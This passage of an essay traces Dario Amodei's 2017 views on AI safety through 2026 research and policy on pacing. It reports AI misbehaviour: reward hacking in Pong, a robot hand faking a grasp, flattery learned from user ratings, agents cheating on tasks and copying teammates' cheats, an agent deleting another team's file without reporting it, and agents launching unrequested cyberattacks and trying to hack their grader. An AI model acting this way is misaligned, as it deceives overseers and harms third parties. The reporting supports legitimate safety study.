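Amodei quoted several figures from memory, and they were roughly right:

| | Interview | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements per Atari game | A few thousand | 5,500 |
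| Length of Atari training | About 10 million timesteps | 50 million timesteps |
| Judgements for a simulated robot's backflip | A few hundred | 900 |
| Human time for the backflip | About 30 minutes | Less than an hour |

Amodei understated what it took to train the backflip by a factor of two or three. He also said that a person had to look at less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, which is correct by the paper's figures. Each judgement covered two clips of 25 timesteps, so 5,500 judgements covered about 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of 50 million. With the 10 million timesteps that Amodei remembered, the share would have been nearly 3%.

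The method worked better on simulated robots than on Atari games. With 700 human judgements, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true reward because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. But in Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. An Atari run needed about five hours of human work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. Because these costs were comparable, the researchers expected diminishing returns from further savings in human time.

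Collecting judgements throughout training turned out to be essential. When the researchers collected them all at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same volley going endlessly. It was exploiting a gap in the reward model, much as the boat had exploited the scoring. Fresh judgements can close such gaps as long as the person can see what is wrong. In one case described in OpenAI's announcement of the paper, the person couldn't, because a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera and only appeared to grasp it. Amodei told Wiblin that the method by no means solved all safety problems, and mentioned AI systems "tricking you" as one that remained.

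### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 the company used it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. The method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to turn a network that predicts text into an assistant.

By 2025 developers had an alternative to learned preferences as a source of reward for some tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely on mathematics and code that a program could check, and used learned preferences for general helpfulness and harmlessness. So preference learning remained in use for the tasks Amodei had wanted it for, where nobody can write a short script to check the answer.

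A model can also learn to exploit people's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The users had rated responses honestly, but their ratings reflected what pleased them in the moment, which was a poor measure of what they wanted from an assistant.

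Developers also now use AI for much of the judging. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, and said that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. This is one approach to scalable supervision, since a model can compare far more responses than any team of contractors. However, errors in the model's judgement can enter the training of later models.

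### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking is still common, though its frequency varies greatly by model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

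OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The small differences among the lowest rates don't mean much, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too big to be chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

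One of Gray Swan's examples shows how the problem has changed since the boat race. An agent asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The boat had only its score to guide it, while this agent had a request in plain English and enough general knowledge to work out why the deletion was a bad idea. The deletion is also a negative side effect in the terms of the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so Gray Swan's "cheating" is broader than Amodei's reward hacking.

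Any such rate also depends on who or what detects the cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses a language model to read the full record of each run. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen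 an empty record.

Vaid told some agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which may have made cheating look permitted. That could explain why a third of them cheated before seeing anyone else do it, but it doesn't explain well why a teammate's example had such a large effect. The 2016 paper treated reward hacking as something a single agent discovers, and its proposed defences don't deal with a cheat that spreads through a shared record.

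### Using what transparency finds

Transparency was not one of the five problems, but Amodei called it an urgent research area. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2016 paper, had worked on Deep Dream, which is famous for its hallucinatory pictures but began as a way to see what most strongly activates a given neuron. Amodei was optimistic that researchers would learn to understand the parts of a network. But a network has more units than anyone can read, and he didn't know whether anyone could turn all that detail into a way of "correcting bad behaviors".

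Amodei returned to the question in April 2025 in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. By then Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one mid-sized model. They were using AI to help identify what the features meant, which partly solves the problem of reading them all. The essay also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei wanted interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

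This was mainly progress in diagnosis. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues came closer to the correction Amodei had asked about. They recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 different characters, and found that the characters differed most in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. They then limited how far the activity could move from the assistant's normal range. This roughly halved harmful responses to prompts designed to make the model adopt another persona, with little or no loss of ability.

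The researchers could intervene using one direction in the network's activity, without understanding every unit. But resembling an assistant is a broad trait, and even with this method the network still gave many harmful responses. It is much less clear whether anyone could find and limit a narrower fault, such as a tendency to cheat only when no one is checking.

### Research with and without feedback

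Two studies from August 2026 test Amodei's faith in feedback loops fairly directly, with AI systems as the researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already described these failures well enough to measure them, so the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. This is good evidence that this kind of work can reduce safety problems that can be scored, though the models were small and agents can hack a score.

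Deciding what to work on gives no such feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts'. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, and more often when only the best of several models is counted, so the result is weak evidence that the model has any ability to judge proposals.

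Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, scored below chance. The experts' choices are an imperfect standard, since people matched them only about three-quarters of the time and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked.

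## Risk, cooperation between developers and the pace of AI

Amodei told Wiblin that a powerful enough AGI could destroy humanity if its developers handled safety badly enough, and saw no reason in principle why this couldn't happen. He also described milder possibilities. An AGI might run the stock market or the whole economy before it was able to do so competently, and the damage could take a long time to undo.

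Amodei agreed with MIRI that human extinction was possible, but he did not think it was the default. He said he generally disagreed with some people at MIRI who thought it was, or who thought that avoiding it meant solving "some incredibly hard math problem". MIRI's later essay *The Problem* calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments step in to halt development.

Misuse was a separate danger, because even an AGI that did exactly what its operators wanted could serve a disturbed person, or an organisation or state whose aims conflicted with everyone else's. Progress on control doesn't reduce this danger and could increase it, since a tyrant would find a controllable AGI more useful. Amodei suggested that the first people to build an AGI might, before using it for anything else, ask it what humanity should do now that it existed. That would require an AGI whose advice could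 be trusted and developers who were able to wait for it.

Amodei put the chance of a late solution to safety at "maybe" better than 50% and described two ways it could happen. Safety might turn out to be an area of machine learning that few people had tried to work on. Or people might be able to keep questions of value for themselves and give AI only technical problems, such as scanning brains. The remaining probability, up to 50%, covers every case in which the answer is still unclear late on, including those where people muddle through, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

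When Wiblin asked whether the risks were overblown, Amodei replied that nobody calls a fire alarm overblown because it once went off for a barbecue. This is a good defence of small precautions, such as a safety team of two, but it doesn't do much to justify large ones, such as slowing down a whole industry.

Three months later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also used the example of an alarm, but to make a different point. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that an alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, since people who see smoke often sit still if everyone around them does. He thought AGI would come with no such signal, so people who waited for one would act too late.

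### The last fraction of a percent

Amodei used self-driving cars to argue for taking the danger seriously. He said that cars that were 99.9% safe had existed for almost a decade, but people needed cars that were 99.999% safe. The first figure means a failure in every 1,000 cases and the second a failure in every 100,000, though Amodei did not say whether a case was a trip, a mile or something else. An AGI would face a far wider range of situations than a car and might do a lot of harm quickly, so testing it to the standard of a car would not be enough.

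Even that standard is hard to test for. If a system gets through $n$ trials without failing, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below $3/n$. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. This assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a machine that might do things nobody has done before. Copying the machine adds to the problem, because if each of the 100,000 copies that Amodei imagined elsewhere in the interview did one task at 99.999% reliability, on average one would fail.

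### "Or even probable"

Amodei returned to the danger in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he denied that misalignment (an AI having aims its developers didn't intend) was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". One common argument for expecting disaster is that power helps with almost any goal, so a model trained on many kinds of task will learn to seek power and eventually take it from people. Amodei thought people who made this argument were mistaking a vague claim about incentives for proof. They assumed that a model pursues a single narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

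This is close to the 2017 view, with more detail about what might go wrong. Amodei argued that models behave oddly for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be focused, persistent and destructive. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect itself to rebel. Another might conclude that it was in a video game whose aim was to eliminate the other players. Amodei also had evidence that hadn't existed in 2017, as developers had since seen models deceive, scheme and attempt blackmail.

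In Shapira's podcast episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking personally, objected that Amodei kept describing people worried about AI as believing that doom is inevitable. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," Stewart said. For him, the question was whether the risk was high enough to justify a change of course.

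Stewart was right about the word "inevitable", but Amodei had also denied that misalignment was probable from first principles, and the two do disagree about that. Stewart put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60–90%, and at over 90% if someone built it with current techniques. Most of Stewart's optimism came from the possibility that nobody would build it. Amodei's point about humanlike motives doesn't settle this disagreement, because power is as useful to an agent with many goals as to an agent with one. The evidence comes from models that people can still mostly correct, so MIRI's objection to relying on tests of weaker systems also applies.

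### Whether more time would help

Near the end of the interview, Wiblin asked whether it would be good for AGI to come sooner. Amodei said that, on safety grounds alone, more time is always better. But he added that some of the hardest safety problems may only be solvable in the last couple of years before it arrives, when there are systems similar enough to AGI to study. In that case, he said, delay "just delays the crunch period". Wiblin compared this to a student who will write an essay the night before it is due, whatever the deadline.

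Amodei's argument against slowing down depends on when the delay happens. If AGI is 20 years away and researchers can work on the hardest problems only in the last two, adding five years at the start still leaves them two useful years. But if developers go at half speed through the last two years, researchers get four. The same reasoning therefore supports slowing down late, though Amodei did not draw that conclusion in 2017.

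A couple of years before the interview, Amodei had often argued that AGI should come soon because the world was relatively peaceful. After a year of instability in Western countries, he was less sure, and wanted AGI to arrive in a stable world with intelligent, reasonable leaders. A brief period of instability would not matter much, but if it was a trend, waiting too long might mean building AGI in worse conditions. Some other catastrophe could also happen while people waited.

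Amodei was not trying to slow AI down, and thought safety work might speed it up a little, "although that's probably a minor effect". Amodei probably underestimated this effect, since learning from human preferences later helped turn language models into popular products. Amodei thought they could not control the pace because it was "happening at the field level", and preferred to work on things they could influence, such as research and relations between laboratories.

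### From transparency to pacing

By 2026 Amodei had some control over the pace of AI, and his public position on regulation changed quickly that year. In his January essay, he called for limited rules while people waited for evidence that might support stronger ones. In June, he concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that this evidence now existed.

The June essay explained why Anthropic had begun with transparency. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that would make developers disclose more about their safety work. Then Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, showed that leading models posed serious risks to cybersecurity.

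Amodei now wanted binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release or reverse it.

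In September Amodei asked for a slowdown in development itself. This idea, known as "pacing", already had some support. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, defined pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability gets built in a given place. But as late as November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means".

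In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. The attacks affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, among others. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them.

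The incident hurt nobody and cost little. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet, and he urged every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own. The incident served as something like the alarm Yudkowsky said was missing, because it was a public event that made it easier to act on a danger people had long discussed.

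Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where the law hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders check their safety.

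Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline covered risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei added that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued.

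The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days looks short next to the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain. He had said in September that this much time could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining it would take between four and twelve such waits, even if companies made no other progress in the meantime.

### A change of mind?

Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called the September essay "a real reversal". Amodei had reversed his position on policy, since he had once disclaimed any wish to slow AI and was now asking governments to help slow it. But his reasoning about time had hardly changed. He wrote that the question for anyone who wanted a slowdown "was always: *what would you do with the extra time*?" In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, studying models to learn about these dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.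 By 2026 models could act as agents and deceive people, so there was something to study. In the 2017 interview's terms, the crunch period had begun, and more time would be useful.

The bacteria comparison is in some tension with Amodei's 2017 argument that even a boat in a video game could teach researchers something about AGI, since the models of 2023 were much closer to AGI than that boat was. The two positions are compatible if research on weak systems is worth doing but not worth delaying a useful technology for. Still, "little sense" is too strong, because an extra year in 2023 would have given researchers more time to work on interpretability, which Amodei was calling urgent by 2025.

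Amodei's hopes for safety seem to have changed more. In 2017, Amodei thought it was perhaps more likely than not that how to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI approached. In September 2026, with powerful AI possibly very near, Amodei wrote that risk prevention needed time to keep up. AGI has not arrived, so the 2017 guess could still prove right.

### From friendship to competition

In 2017, Amodei's plan for avoiding an arms race was for the people at the main laboratories to know and like each other. Amodei had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and the joint paper on human preferences was partly an attempt to get OpenAI and DeepMind working together. Amodei thought friends could settle disagreements without fear or uncertainty, but wondered how this would scale to many organisations.

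Cooperation did not last even within OpenAI. Amodei had told Wiblin that he wanted to stay there and work on safety until AGI, but he left less than three and a half years later and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied leaving because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because it was selling products. He said the disagreement was about how to build AI, and that he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's.

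In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making company under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned this company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and the two organisations were now competing for the same customers and investors while needing to cooperate.

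Amodei hoped to make use of this competition. In the November essay, Amodei described the idea behind Anthropic as a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. When a candidate accepted a job because of some practice, Amodei would ask them to tell the companies they had turned down, which then usually became much more interested in it. Amodei acknowledged that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, getting ahead also speeds up the whole field.

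The September essay was a good test of this. Sam Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. In October Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six people from METR, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

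So rivals did copy a practice quickly, but a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down. Mowshowitz objected more broadly that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He argued that the harm outweighs the benefit if even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

### Who should do the pacing

Competition also made cooperation legally risky. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. In 2017, two research laboratories could discuss going slower without alarming anyone, but companies that sell rival products can look like a cartel agreeing to limit supply. Amodei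 had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Dave Karpf doubted that the industry could police itself at all. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and that large fines back them up. Without that support, evaluators would work beside people earning far more, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that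 it had not delayed Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

Karpf was less fair in claiming that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and the September essay called on governments to make evaluators compulsory. But until a law passes, the evaluators depend on the companies' consent, as Karpf feared. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, as it did with the October assessment. This kind of access is still better than none. In a line Ball quoted, Amodei admitted that when Anthropic writes its own risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

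Axios reported in December that the Trump adviser David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The criticism has some merit, because a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also argued that a slowdown could be sincere and still be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Yet parts of the plan would be an odd choice for a company that wanted only to protect itself. The testing rules apply to the largest models, a speed limit would restrain the leaders most, and Amodei asked for companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

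China is the hardest case for cooperation. When Wiblin asked in 2017 whether there were other groups worth knowing about, such as government projects or anything in China, Amodei said "Not that I'm aware of." By 2026 he wanted the United States to work with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. The restrictions make cooperation harder, because China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind. Lifland and colleagues argued that the United States could start slowing down without China. Slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, they argued, because those companies learn from American models and might steal American methods.
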